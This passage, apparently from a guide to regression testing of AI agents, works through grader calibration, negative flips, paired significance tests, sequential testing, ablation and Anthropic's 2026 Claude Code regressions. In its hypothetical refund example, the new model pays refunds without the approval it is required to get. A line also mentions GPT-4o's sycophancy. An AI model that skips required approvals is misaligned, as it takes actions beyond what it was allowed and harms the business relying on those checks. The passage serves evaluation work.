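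To estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁, people have to grade a calibration set of runs that the model grader has also scored. The share of human-approved runs that the grader passed gives *q*₁, and the share of human-rejected runs that it failed gives *q*₀. Scoring more runs with the model grader alone doesn't reduce the uncertainty in these estimates.

Skipping the correction sometimes gives a more precise estimate. Suppose employees grade 200 of the old agent's runs, 180 of them good and 20 bad, and the model grader then scores an unlimited number. Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected success rate is still uncertain by about 6 points either way. Using the 200 human grades alone would reduce the uncertainty to about 4 points. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the grader would need to be right on roughly 93% of both good and bad runs before the correction gave the more precise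 estimate.

Lee and colleagues found the same thing in practice. They compared seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on using the human grades directly. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The shop should therefore grade payments with code, which avoids most of this problem, and use model graders only for matters such as the explanation of a refusal. If a release depends on a small difference in one of those, employees should grade the runs themselves.

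### When the grader treats the two versions differently

Using one calibration set for both versions assumes that *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the same for both. A new model can easily break this assumption. If its mistakes sound more convincing, for example, the grader might pass 50% of its bad runs instead of 20%. With a true success rate of 85%, its score would then be 0.9 × 85% + 0.5 × 15% = 84%, compared with the old agent's 83%. Correcting that score with the old error rates gives 91.4%. The true success rate fell from 90% to 85%, but the raw score rose by 1 point and the corrected score by 1.4.

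*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real models. It compares the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, using two model graders. Positive numbers in the table favour Gemma.

| Estimate of the difference, in points | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
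| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Formula with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Separate human-graded sample for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw scores and the shared correction both ranked the wrong model first, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Both graders were much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Correcting each model's score separately, using the grader's error rates on that model's answers, removed the confident error but gave intervals roughly 100 points wide.

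The last row uses PPI++, which starts from the average human grade on a sample of each version's runs. It then raises or lowers that estimate depending on whether the grader's average is higher or lower on the full test than on the sample. If the grader is poor, the adjustment is small and the estimate stays close to the human average. Here, PPI++ got the direction of the difference between versions right but greatly overstated its size.

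These graders were exceptionally poor on biology, and a team that finds *J* near 0.1 should stop using the grader. Fiedler's mathematics questions are more worrying. The true difference between the two models was only 0.3 points, and the graders' error rates didn't clearly differ between them. Yet the raw scores put Qwen about 4 points ahead, and the shared correction widened that to 5.7 points with one grader and 8.9 with the other. So a team can't trust a close result even when it finds no clear difference in error rates.

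Lee and colleagues prefer the formula to PPI++ because it stays unbiased when the share of good runs differs between the calibration set and the test set. They note that graders may also respond to features such as length and style. This can make comparisons between versions less reliable, since a new model usually writes differently from the old one. Grading a sample from each version is safer if the team has the resources.

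### Keeping the comparison fair

The shop's employees grade runs from both versions without knowing which version produced them, and the team uses their grades to estimate the model grader's error rates on each version. At a success rate of 90%, 100 runs contain only about 10 bad ones, which is too few to estimate how often the grader passes bad work. The team can add known failures from the support queue and from the deliberately damaged agents it made for mutation testing. These failures give only a rough guide, because the grader may judge them differently from the new version's own mistakes.

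When the employees and the grader disagree, somebody should read the run before changing anything. Arize points out that disagreements often expose a gap in the rubric or show that the team never agreed on what success meant. Descript, the video-editing company, has its product team write the criteria for its model graders and periodically checks the graders against human judgments.

The team then freezes the grader for the whole comparison. Arize recommends giving the grader's model, prompt, rubric and output format a single version number, since changing any of them can change the scores. Suppose the shop switches to a stricter grader that passes 85% of good runs and 10% of bad ones. The new grader is better, with a *J* of 0.75, but it would lower the score of an agent with a true success rate of 90% from 83% to 77.5%. If a new agent had that same success rate, comparing its score under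 the new grader with the old agent's stored score would show a false regression of 5.5 points.

The team therefore regrades the old version's stored transcripts whenever the grader changes, just as it does after amending a criterion. This includes repairs to a code grader, such as making it accept "$60.00" as well as "$60". To rerun graders that query the database, the team also has to save a copy of the database at the end of each trial.

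### Reading transcripts from both versions

According to Arize's report of his talk, Marius Buleandra of Anthropic tested a new model as a data analyst and found that it beat its predecessor by nine points. He was about to pass the result on to Anthropic's researchers when he opened the transcripts. The new model tended to add a LIMIT clause to its database queries, which caps the number of rows returned. This is a reasonable way to keep a query manageable, but it also happened to avoid a defect in the test harness. Much of the gain disappeared once Buleandra fixed the defect.

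Arize, which sells evaluation software, doesn't name the two models or say how much of the gain remained. The mechanism is still plausible, and calibrating the grader would not have revealed it, because the grader could have scored every run correctly while a broken harness kept causing the old model to fail.

Reading only the new version's failures biases the comparison in its favor. Suppose the new refund agent fails 40 of the 400 cases, and the team reads those transcripts and overturns 10 verdicts as grader errors. The new version gains 2.5 points, which is more than the shop's margin. The old version may have just as many wrongly failed runs, but it gains nothing because nobody read them.

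The shop's employees therefore read the two transcripts side by side whenever the versions get different verdicts, whichever version passed. They also read a random sample of runs that passed under both versions, because reading failures can only expose a grader that is too strict. If 2 of 20 sampled passes turn out to be refunds paid without confirming who was asking, the grader is missing a check, and the team has to add it and regrade both versions.

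## Deciding whether a difference is a regression

After checking its graders, the shop runs each version of the refund agent once on all 400 cases. The old version succeeds in 340 and the new one in 348, so the success rate rises from 85% to 87%. These totals don't show which cases each version solved or whether the gain would appear again in a second run.

### Negative flips

Matching the results case by case gives a fuller picture:

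| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version succeeds** | 316 | 24 |
| **Old version fails** | 32 | 28 |

The 24 cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong are *negative flips*. The 32 that changed from wrong to right are *positive flips*, for a net gain of eight. Eight positive flips and no negative ones would have produced the same totals without breaking anything that worked before.

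Researchers calculate the rate of negative flips in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides the number of flips by the number of cases tested, which gives 24/400, or 6%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the number of cases the old version got right, which gives 24/340, or 7.1%.

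The first rate is the share of the whole suite that got worse. The second is the chance that something that used to work has stopped working, which is closer to what an existing customer cares about. The two are close here because the old agent solved most of the suite, but they can differ widely when the old version is weak, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. After one update in Sheng and Lu's study, the new model failed 248 of the 449 maths problems that the old model had solved. Their rate for this update is 55%, but the 248 problems are only about 5% of the 5,000 in the benchmark.

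### How often updates cause them

Negative flips can appear even when the new model is no worse than the old one. Yan and colleagues at Amazon compared two image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. Both labelled 78.3% of the test images correctly, but their results differed on 10.4% of the images. If each classifier alone was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of the test images without changing overall accuracy. Replacing AlexNet, an early classifier, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still caused negative flips on about 3% of images.

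Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, found the same thing in language models. They took five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, released between March 2022 and September 2023, and treated each of the ten pairs as an update. The models labelled online comments and software discussions as toxic or harmless, using four prompts. Across all updates, 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong. When an update raised accuracy, it still broke at least one answer 87.9% of the time.

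A test with up to 1,000 comments can easily produce one broken answer, so it matters more that the losses clustered. In the set of software discussions, 90% of the negative flips were on toxic ones, which made up only 42.5% of the set. Ma and colleagues argue that treating every flip as a failed test is unworkable and that an overall average is too coarse to help anybody fix a prompt. They recommend setting a threshold for each slice, as the shop does.

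*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) measured flips between versions of open models such as Meta's Llama, with each version trained for particular tasks. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday language understanding, moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy only from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of all answers went from right to wrong, and slightly more went from wrong to right.

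Negative flips were most common where the overall gain was small. From Microsoft's Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, accuracy on the same test more than doubled, from 32.4% to 69.8%, and negative flips were only 2.5% of all cases. Part of the contrast with Llama 1 arises because Phi 1 had few right answers to lose. Phi 1.5 got 7.6% of those wrong, compared with 14.1% for the update from Llama 1.

The study's highest negative flip rates, around half of all cases for most updates, were for summaries of conversations. These rates should be discounted somewhat, because Echterhoff and colleagues counted a negative flip whenever a summary's ROUGE-1 score fell by any amount. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person, so a harmless change of wording could count. Comparing two equally good models this way would give a rate near 50%.

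The same study also counted cases that both versions got wrong in different ways, because users may have learned to cope with the old mistake. Both versions failed 28 of the shop's cases, and somebody should read those transcripts too. If the old agent wrongly passed a claim to an employee and the new one pays it twice, no flip appears in the table, but the shop is worse off.

All these models are long out of date. In August 2026, Sheng and Lu published more recent evidence from five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, covering six benchmarks of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations of update and benchmark, but the new models got wrong between 2.6% and 55.2% of the cases that the old ones had got right. The lowest figure came from school mathematics, where Qwen 3 failed 31 of the 1,196 problems that Qwen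 2.5 had solved. The highest came from Mistral's update on harder mathematics, even though overall accuracy there rose by 1.8 points.

Sheng and Lu mainly wanted to predict which answers would flip, so that a system could send risky requests back to the old model. The new model's low confidence was the best warning on multiple-choice questions, while on harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities the two versions gave to the same text often helped. No signal was best in every case. They tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model in three of the combinations, and only one clearly improved, by 1.8 points. In the other two, the old model got about as many requests wrong as it corrected.

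The study has limits that matter for the shop. Its models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none used tools or an explicit reasoning phase. Some of the programming results rest on 10 to 17 flips. Most importantly, each model answered each question once. Sheng and Lu always took the most probable next token, so their results are reproducible but don't show how many of the lost answers had been reliable. The old Mistral model solved only a small part of the harder mathematics set, and some of its 449 successes may have been close to luck.

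### Applying the shop's criteria

The shop's first criterion allows overall success to fall by at most 2 points, and the team has to show that any fall is smaller than that. The observed difference is a gain:

(32 − 24) / 400 = 2 points

The team then needs the standard error, which measures how much this difference would typically vary if it repeated the comparison with similar cases. Since both versions faced the same 400 cases, only the flips contribute:

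√(24 + 32 − (32 − 24)²/400) / 400 = 1.87 points

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −1.7 to +5.7 points. The data are compatible with a small loss but not with one as large as 2 points, so the new version meets the criterion.

The new version met the criterion because the team paired the results by case. If the team had treated them as two unrelated samples of 400, the interval would have run from −2.8 to +6.8 points and the new version would have missed the criterion. Some cases are hard for both versions and some are easy for both, and pairing removes that variation from the comparison.

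The second criterion concerns the eight slices:

| Cases | Old version succeeds | New version succeeds | Losses | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 above the approval limit | 46 | 34 | 14 | 2 |
| 350 in the other seven slices | 294 | 314 | 10 | 30 |
| All 400 | 340 | 348 | 24 | 32 |

If the two versions were equally good at refunds above the limit, each flip would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The slice has 16 flips, and the chance of getting two or fewer heads in 16 tosses is 137/65,536. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a probability of about 0.004. The threshold for each of the eight slices is 0.05/8, or 0.00625, so the loss is still statistically significant after the correction. The new version fails the second criterion, and the old version stays in service.

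If the new agent had solved one more of the lost cases, leaving 13 losses and 2 gains, the probability would have been 0.0074 and the slice would not have been flagged. The team should still apply its rule as written, but it should also report how uncertain the size of the loss is. The observed fall is 24 points, but with only 50 cases the true fall could be from roughly 10 to 38.

The third criterion needs no statistics. The new version also fails it if even one of the 14 losses is a payment without approval.

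Bhardwaj recommends the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which is slightly less strict than the shop's. The smallest probability among the slices must still be below 0.05/8, but the next smallest only has to be below 0.05/7, and so on, stopping at the first slice that misses its threshold. The chance of any false alarm stays at or below 5%. The threshold for the worst slice is the same, so the verdict here would not have changed, but a second damaged slice is easier to detect.

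### Flips that nobody caused

Suppose both versions solve a case 90% of the time. In a single run of each, the chance that the old version succeeds and the new one fails is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. A suite of 400 such cases would show about 36 negative flips even if the agent had not changed. In general, an unchanged success rate *p* produces negative flips at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 25% for a case solved half the time and about 2% for the kettle claim, which is solved 98% of the time. A negative flip is therefore much better evidence of a real change in a reliable case than in an unreliable one.

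This noise doesn't invalidate the two tests above, because chance produces gains as often as losses and the tests allow for both. But the tests can't show which of the 24 are real losses and which come from lucky or unlucky trials.

Random variation doesn't explain every flip. Ma and colleagues ran their models 20 times on the same input with the randomness turned up, and in 63.8% of the regressions the model gave the same answer all 20 times, so these were not just borderline cases. They note that language models can still vary with the randomness set to zero, so using that setting doesn't fully solve the problem. The shop also needs to test the setting its customers will get.

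The simplest check is to compare the old version with itself. Suppose the team runs the old agent on the suite a second time, and 12 of the 340 cases it had solved now fail, two of them above the approval limit. The new version failed 24 of those cases, 14 of them above the limit. Both runs therefore lost ten cases in the other seven slices, and the difference between them is in large refunds. One repeat gives only a rough estimate of the noise, so several are better, but even one would keep the team from investigating ten failures that might well be noise.

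To examine individual cases, the team reruns each version, say, 20 times on each of the 24 negative flips, which takes 960 trials. If the old version solves the $140 coat case 19 times and the new one solves it 7 times, the loss is real. If the scores on a question about delivery are 17 and 16, the original flip was probably chance. The team excludes the original trials from these counts because it selected the cases by their results in those trials.

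Rerunning only the new version saves money, but it leaves the old version with a perfect score on all 24 cases. Because the old version may have solved some of them by luck, even an unchanged agent would look worse when rerun.

Rerunning only the failures and accepting any pass distorts the result in the opposite direction. Suppose the true success rate on 400 cases has fallen from 90% to 80%. The new version fails about 80 of them. If the team retries those once, about 64 pass and the score rises to 96%, so a 10-point fall looks like a 6-point gain. Retrying the old version's failures too is fairer, but it raises the old score to 99% and shows a fall of only 3 points. Customers, who get one attempt each, still experience the full 10-point fall.

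Repeated trials also have to be independent, and Bhardwaj points out two ways they may not be. Some suppliers store replies to identical requests, so 20 trials could produce 20 copies of one reply. A supplier may also update its model partway through the test. If the team alternates between the old and new versions of its system during the same hours, such an update affects both versions rather than only the one that ran later.

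### At least once or every time

When each case is run several times, the team has to choose how to summarise the trials, and the choice changes how serious a regression looks. If an agent succeeds in 75% of trials, its chance of at least one success in three (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, or 98%, and its chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3) is 0.75³, or 42%.

Suppose success on a case falls from 90% to 80%:

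| Measure | Old version | New version | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| pass@3 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| pass^3 | 72.9% | 51.2% | 21.7 |

The regression would hardly show up in pass@3 but would appear at twice its size in pass^3. The noise grows too, so the larger drop isn't automatically easier to establish. A shop might prefer pass^3 if the same customers come back often, since it approximates the chance that three similar claims in a row all go well.

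The team has to calculate pass^3 for each case and then average the results, rather than cube the average success rate of the whole suite. Two agents with the same 60% average can have very different results: one that always solves the same six cases out of ten has a pass^3 of 60%, while one that solves every case 60% of the time has a pass^3 of only 22%.

Even for a single case, cubing the observed success rate overestimates, on average, the chance that three trials all succeed, because lucky results raise the cube by more than unlucky ones lower it. If 8 out of 10 trials succeeded, one can instead count the groups of three trials that contain only successes. These make up 56 of the 120 possible groups, or 47%, whereas cubing 0.8 gives 51%.

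### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Bhardwaj checks a version against a fixed threshold by calculating a confidence interval for its success rate. The version passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

In his example, the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its trials. The 95% interval runs from about 79% to 96% after 50 trials and from 83% to 94% after 100. Both intervals include 85%, so neither result is conclusive. The agent passes only after 200 trials, when the same 90% success rate puts the lower end of the interval just above 85%.

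The shop can apply the same idea to differences. An interval from −1.7 to +5.7 points passes a 2-point margin, while one from −6 to −3 would fail. An interval from −3 to +4 would be inconclusive, so the old version would stay in service for now.

Bhardwaj's separate rule for comparing two versions is less convincing. A version fails only if a statistical test detects a fall and the observed fall is also at least δ, the smallest fall that matters. He gives a number of trials that is supposed to detect a true fall of δ at least 90% of the time. But if the true fall is exactly δ, the observed fall will be smaller than δ about half the time, and the version then can't fail, so the chance of detection is nearer 50%. A team that wants to catch 10-point falls reliably under this rule would have to set δ well below 10 points.

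### How many trials a verdict needs

The number of trials depends on the size of the fall, on the false alarms the team will accept, and on the *power* it wants, which is the chance of detecting a fall that is really there. When the team runs both versions on independent cases, the usual formula for each version is

*n* = (*z*_α + *z*_β)² × [*p*_old(1 − *p*_old) + *p*_new(1 − *p*_new)] / (*p*_old − *p*_new)²

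where *z*_α is 1.645 for a 5% chance of a false alarm in one direction, and *z*_β is 1.282 for 90% power or 0.842 for 80%. For a fall from 90% to 80% with 90% power, this gives 8.57 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 215 trials.

| Fall in success | What the team compares | Power | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | New version with a fixed threshold | 90% | About 100 |
| 90% to 80% | Two versions, both sampled | 90% | About 215 of each |
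| 80% to 77% | Two versions, both sampled | 80% | About 2,300 of each |

All three rows assume a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5%. The first row needs the fewest trials because it treats the 90% as known. That is appropriate when the 90% is a promise written into a contract, but not when it is an estimate from a limited test of the old version.

Halving the fall roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to detect it, because the formula squares the difference. The 3-point loss in the last row is about the size of the 3% fall found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a team running a few hundred trials would usually miss it.

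Pairing reduces the number of cases needed. In the refund comparison, 14% of the cases switched between passing and failing. If that share held, the shop could detect a 3-point fall with 80% power using about 960 cases, each run once by both versions. With its 400 cases, the smallest fall it could detect with the same power is about 4.7 points.

By the same arithmetic, the shop's first criterion would block about four out of five harmless updates. With 400 cases and one trial each, the new version has to score at least 1.7 points higher than the old one before the interval clears the 2-point margin. A version that was truly just as good would do that only about 19% of the time. The new agent passed partly because it really did do better on most slices.

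The shop could accept a wider margin or run more trials. If nearly all the flips on a harmless update are noise, about seven trials per case would give an equally good version an 80% chance of passing. At Bhardwaj's prices of 3 cents to $15 a trial, the 2,800 trials needed for each version would cost between $84 and $42,000. Either way, the shop has to record the change before the next comparison.

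Repeating trials on the same 400 cases shows whether success changed on those cases. To be confident about the claims customers will send next month, the shop needs new cases. If the new agent can't handle gift cards, for example, it will fail the gift-card order in all seven trials, but the team will have learned about only one situation.

### Stopping early

Most comparisons don't need their full number of trials. If the first 15 of 100 trials all fail, the team can skip the other 85. But stopping as soon as the result looks good produces false findings, as Li's 75% false alarm rate showed. A sequential test lets a team check the results after every trial by requiring evidence strong enough to account for the repeated checks.

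The best-known sequential test is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which Bhardwaj adapts to agents. Suppose the shop wants to distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 80%. It keeps a score that starts at zero. Each success lowers the score by 0.118, the logarithm of 0.9/0.8, because a success is slightly more likely at 90%. Each failure raises it by 0.693, the logarithm of 2, because a failure is twice as likely at 80%. The version passes if the score falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to 2.89. Those limits keep the chance of wrongly failing a 90% agent to about 5%, and of wrongly passing an 80% agent to about 10%.

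Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail. Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 trials whether the true success rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for a test with a fixed number of trials. Bhardwaj's worked example gives 34 for the 80% agent, but that doesn't follow from his formula. A true rate in between takes longer, roughly 80 trials on average at 85%, and an unlucky test can take many more. The team should set a maximum number of trials in advance and call the result inconclusive if the test reaches it.

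Like the first row of the table above, this version of the test compares one agent with fixed rates, so it doesn't allow for uncertainty about the old version.

Bhardwaj claims that sequential testing with his own tool cut the number of trials by much more than half, from 100 to 22 (78%), at the same level of reliability. The figure comes from his cost comparison, in which every trial succeeded, so the score fell by the same amount after each trial and every test ended after 22 trials. Testing an agent that sometimes fails would take more trials.

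Bhardwaj also claims a saving of 100% for his full system, which draws its verdicts from stored transcripts and runs no new trials. This can work for checking an old version's transcripts against a new rule, but it can't show whether a new version regressed, because the new version has to run before it has any transcripts. He concedes this elsewhere in his report. Stored results from the old version can still halve the cost of a comparison if nothing around that version has changed since.

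Another of Bhardwaj's techniques tests for changes in behaviour rather than success. It reduces each transcript to a list of numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and what the trial cost, then tests whether the whole list has shifted between versions. He reports in one table that this detected behavioural changes 86% of the time, although a figure caption gives 79%. None of those changes was a regression in success. Such a shift gives the shop a reason to read some transcripts. An agent that stops calling the policy tool deserves attention even if its refunds are still correct, but one that merely takes fewer steps may have improved.

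### When no failures appear

A test that records no serious failures is easy to misread, because a system that fails rarely can also produce that result. Suppose a later version of the refund agent completes 300 trials with large claims and never pays one without approval. An agent with a true violation rate of 1% would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of doing the same, so a rate just under 1% is still compatible with the result.

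The *rule of three* is a shortcut for calculating this limit. When *n* independent trials show no failures, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the system passes all 50 cases above the approval limit once, its failure rate could therefore still be close to 6%. The shop would need 3,000 trials without a failure to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 1 in 1,000.

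Those trials also have to resemble the claims that customers make. Running the same 50 cases six times gives 300 trials, but if none of the cases has a customer splitting one claim across two conversations, a violation that occurs only in that situation will never appear.

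## Finding which part of the system caused a regression

Of the 50 cases above the approval limit, the new refund agent failed 14 that the old version passed, and passed only two that the old version failed. These results show a regression but not its cause. In this version, the team switched to a newer model and rewrote part of the prompt to suit it. Either change could have caused the regression, and so could an edit to a tool or policy document in the same week.

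### Why the scores of the parts don't add up

A team that tests each part separately and looks for a low score may not find one, even when the whole system fails much more often than any single part. A large refund, for example, takes five steps: finding the order, reading the policy, working out the amount, getting approval and issuing the refund. Suppose each step succeeds 98% of the time and the steps fail independently. All five then succeed 0.98⁵ of the time, or about 90%, so about one customer in ten gets the wrong result. To reach 98% overall, each step would have to succeed about 99.6% of the time.

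In practice, several steps often fail on the same request. If all five steps fail on the same 2% of requests, perhaps the ones with garbled order numbers, the agent succeeds 98% of the time. If no two steps ever fail on the same request, it succeeds 90% of the time. Each step scores 98% in both cases, so the team has to run the whole system to find out how well it works.

Scoring the steps in order helps locate the cause of a regression. Microsoft's *Hierarchical Waterfall Evaluation of Query Classification, Retrieval & Generation* (2025) describes a system in which a router sends each question to one or more specialist agents, which find documents and write an answer. The engineers scored document retrieval only on correctly routed questions, so that the router's mistakes wouldn't lower the retrieval score. If a team scores each step only on cases where all the earlier steps succeeded, it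 can multiply the success rates to get the overall rate without assuming that failures are independent.

A step's score can fall even when nobody has changed that step. Suppose a router sends 700 of 1,000 questions to the right agent, and retrieval succeeds on 630 of those, or 90%. A better router sends 850 to the right agent, but the extra 150 questions are harder, and retrieval succeeds on only 105 of them. Retrieval's score drops to 735 out of 850, or 86%, although the system as a whole has improved.

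Improving one part can also make the whole system worse. Suppose the order tool has always reported delivery dates one day too late, and somebody changed the prompt so that the agent subtracts a day. When an engineer corrects the tool, it passes more of its own tests. But the agent now subtracts a day from a correct date, so it turns away customers who write on the 30th day.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) examines an image-captioning system in which one model detected objects, a second wrote possible captions and a third ranked them. People corrected the output of individual models by hand to see how each correction changed the final caption. In an example that *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) discusses, correcting the list of detected objects made the caption worse. The system now described a person wearing glasses, though the detector had found no person. The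 corrected list gave more weight to the glasses, and the language model probably rated a person in glasses as more plausible than a teddy bear in glasses.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that improving one model can harm the models that depend on it, even after developers retrain those models. Their experiments included a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians.

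### Reverting changes and testing combinations

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises ruling out the grader and the test environment before blaming the agent. The shop has already checked its graders. It next needs to record the exact version and settings of every part of the system for both the old and new agents, including stored data and any experiments running for only some users. If the record leaves something out, the team may spend days comparing two prompts when the difference is a new returns policy.

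The team then reproduces the fault on the exact build that customers would use, with the same settings and data. A developer's copy often contains unreleased changes that can hide a fault or cause a different one. If the fault appears in only one build, the differences between the two can help locate the cause.

With the fault reproduced, the team reverts one change at a time, keeping everything else the same. Here it has only two changes, so it can run all four combinations. It runs the 50 cases above the approval limit ten times with each:

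| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 92% | 91% |
| **New model** | 93% | 68% |

An engineer who adds each change separately to the old version finds nothing wrong. The new prompt costs 1 point and the new model gains 1, so together they should leave success at 92%. It is actually 68%. The missing 24 points are the *interaction*, the part of the result that the separate effects don't explain:

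68 − 93 − 91 + 92 = −24 points

The new prompt contains the line "Settle each claim in one conversation where possible." In the transcripts, the old model still waits for an employee to approve large refunds. The new model follows the line more literally and pays the coat customer $100 on the spot instead of requesting approval for $140.

Starting from the broken version gives a different impression. An engineer who reverts only the prompt sees success return to 93% and blames the prompt, while a colleague who reverts only the model gets 91% and blames the model. Both have removed the fault, but neither has learned that it takes both changes to cause it. If the shop restores the old model but keeps the new prompt, the fault may return with the next model upgrade.

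Reverting one change at a time can also miss a fault. If either change alone were enough to break the agent, success would stay low after the team reverted only one, and neither would seem to matter. Adding each change separately to the old version would expose this fault, but it would miss a fault that appears only when both changes are present. The team therefore needs all four results, with neither change, each change alone, and both together.

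A team can't test every combination of a longer list of changes, but it can test pairs, starting with those that affect the same behaviour. Ten changes form only 45 pairs. If the changes were made one after another, the team can also test the version halfway through the sequence and keep halving the range that contains the fault. This finds one bad change among 16 in four comparisons, if the fault appeared at one point and stayed. Each comparison still needs enough trials, because a wrong result caused by chance sends the search into the wrong half.

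### The Claude Code regressions of 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Checks before release |
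|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Internal tests found slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by staff |
| A length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Several weeks of internal testing, with no regressions in the evaluations that Anthropic ran |

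Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the interface seemed frozen. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The company made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and Anthropic eventually reversed the change. Internal tests had measured a loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says that internal testing failed to catch any of the three problems, which isn't quite right for this one.

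The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can refer to why it made each edit. It also caches recently processed text to make the next request cheaper. Cached text would be gone after an hour without activity, so Anthropic decided to remove old reasoning once when a user resumed a session that had been idle that long. Because of the bug, the software removed it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current task disappeared. Claude kept working, but it became forgetful and repetitive and chose odd tools. Each removal also caused another cache miss, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

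The third change was meant to make Claude Opus 4.7, a new and wordier model, more concise. A line in Claude Code's system prompt, its standing instructions, limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. The line was released with the new model on 16 April, but it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

### Why the cause was hard to find

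By Anthropic's dates, only the first two changes were live at the same time, for 12 days, but each change affected different users. The caching fault, for example, would have affected only programmers who left a session idle for an hour, and those who resumed old sessions every morning would have met it constantly. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. It began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

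Two unrelated experiments made the caching fault even harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested external builds. Testing the public build is therefore necessary but not always enough. A test for this fault also has to leave a session idle for over an hour, or simulate the wait, and then continue for several turns. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

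Anthropic found the prompt fault by *ablation*, which means removing one part of a system to see what it contributed. Investigators removed lines from the system prompt and measured the effect with a broader set of evaluations than the company had used before release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the length limit.

The post says that the length limit hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", which it doesn't name. OpenAI also blamed a combination of changes for GPT-4o's sycophancy. Removing a line from the full prompt can reveal this kind of interaction because the other lines are still there. Adding the same line to an older prompt without those other lines might not have revealed the drop in quality.

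Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how many trials the 3% figure is based on, and confirming a drop that small can take thousands of trials. If the company checked dozens of evaluations, one might have shown a drop by chance, although finding it in two models makes that less likely.

Anthropic promised several changes:

- More of its staff will use the exact public build.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, with further ablations to measure what each line does.
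- New tools will make prompt changes easier to review, and changes meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- Changes that might reduce intelligence will get a longer trial period, broader evaluations and a gradual rollout.

The company is also improving its automated code reviewer. Given the faulty caching change and the other code needed to understand it, the reviewer found the error with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. The reviewer already had a reason to look for a fault in that code, so this test doesn't show how often it would find one in ordinary use.

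All of this is the company's own account, and outsiders can check only parts of it. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo independently analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching before editing to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. In InfoQ's view, the symptoms she reported closely match the three causes Anthropic gave, though the post doesn't confirm all of her claims.

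Other users disputed parts of the account. One commenter suspected that Anthropic had cleared old reasoning to cut its own costs and used faster responses as an excuse. A Reddit user reported that instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after the announced reversal. That user's workaround succeeded, but it countered five suspected problems at once. It is therefore only weak evidence that the length limit did the damage, although InfoQ treats it as confirmation.

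### Replacing parts with recorded or scripted ones

When the refund agent fails, the team can change one part of the system at a time and keep the rest fixed. Kohl and colleagues also use stand-ins, such as a model that returns pre-written replies, to trace faults. They test the parts first, then the connections, and finally the whole agent, stopping at the first level that fails. If the refund tool works by itself but receives the wrong amount from the agent, the fault is probably in the connection or in the model's request.

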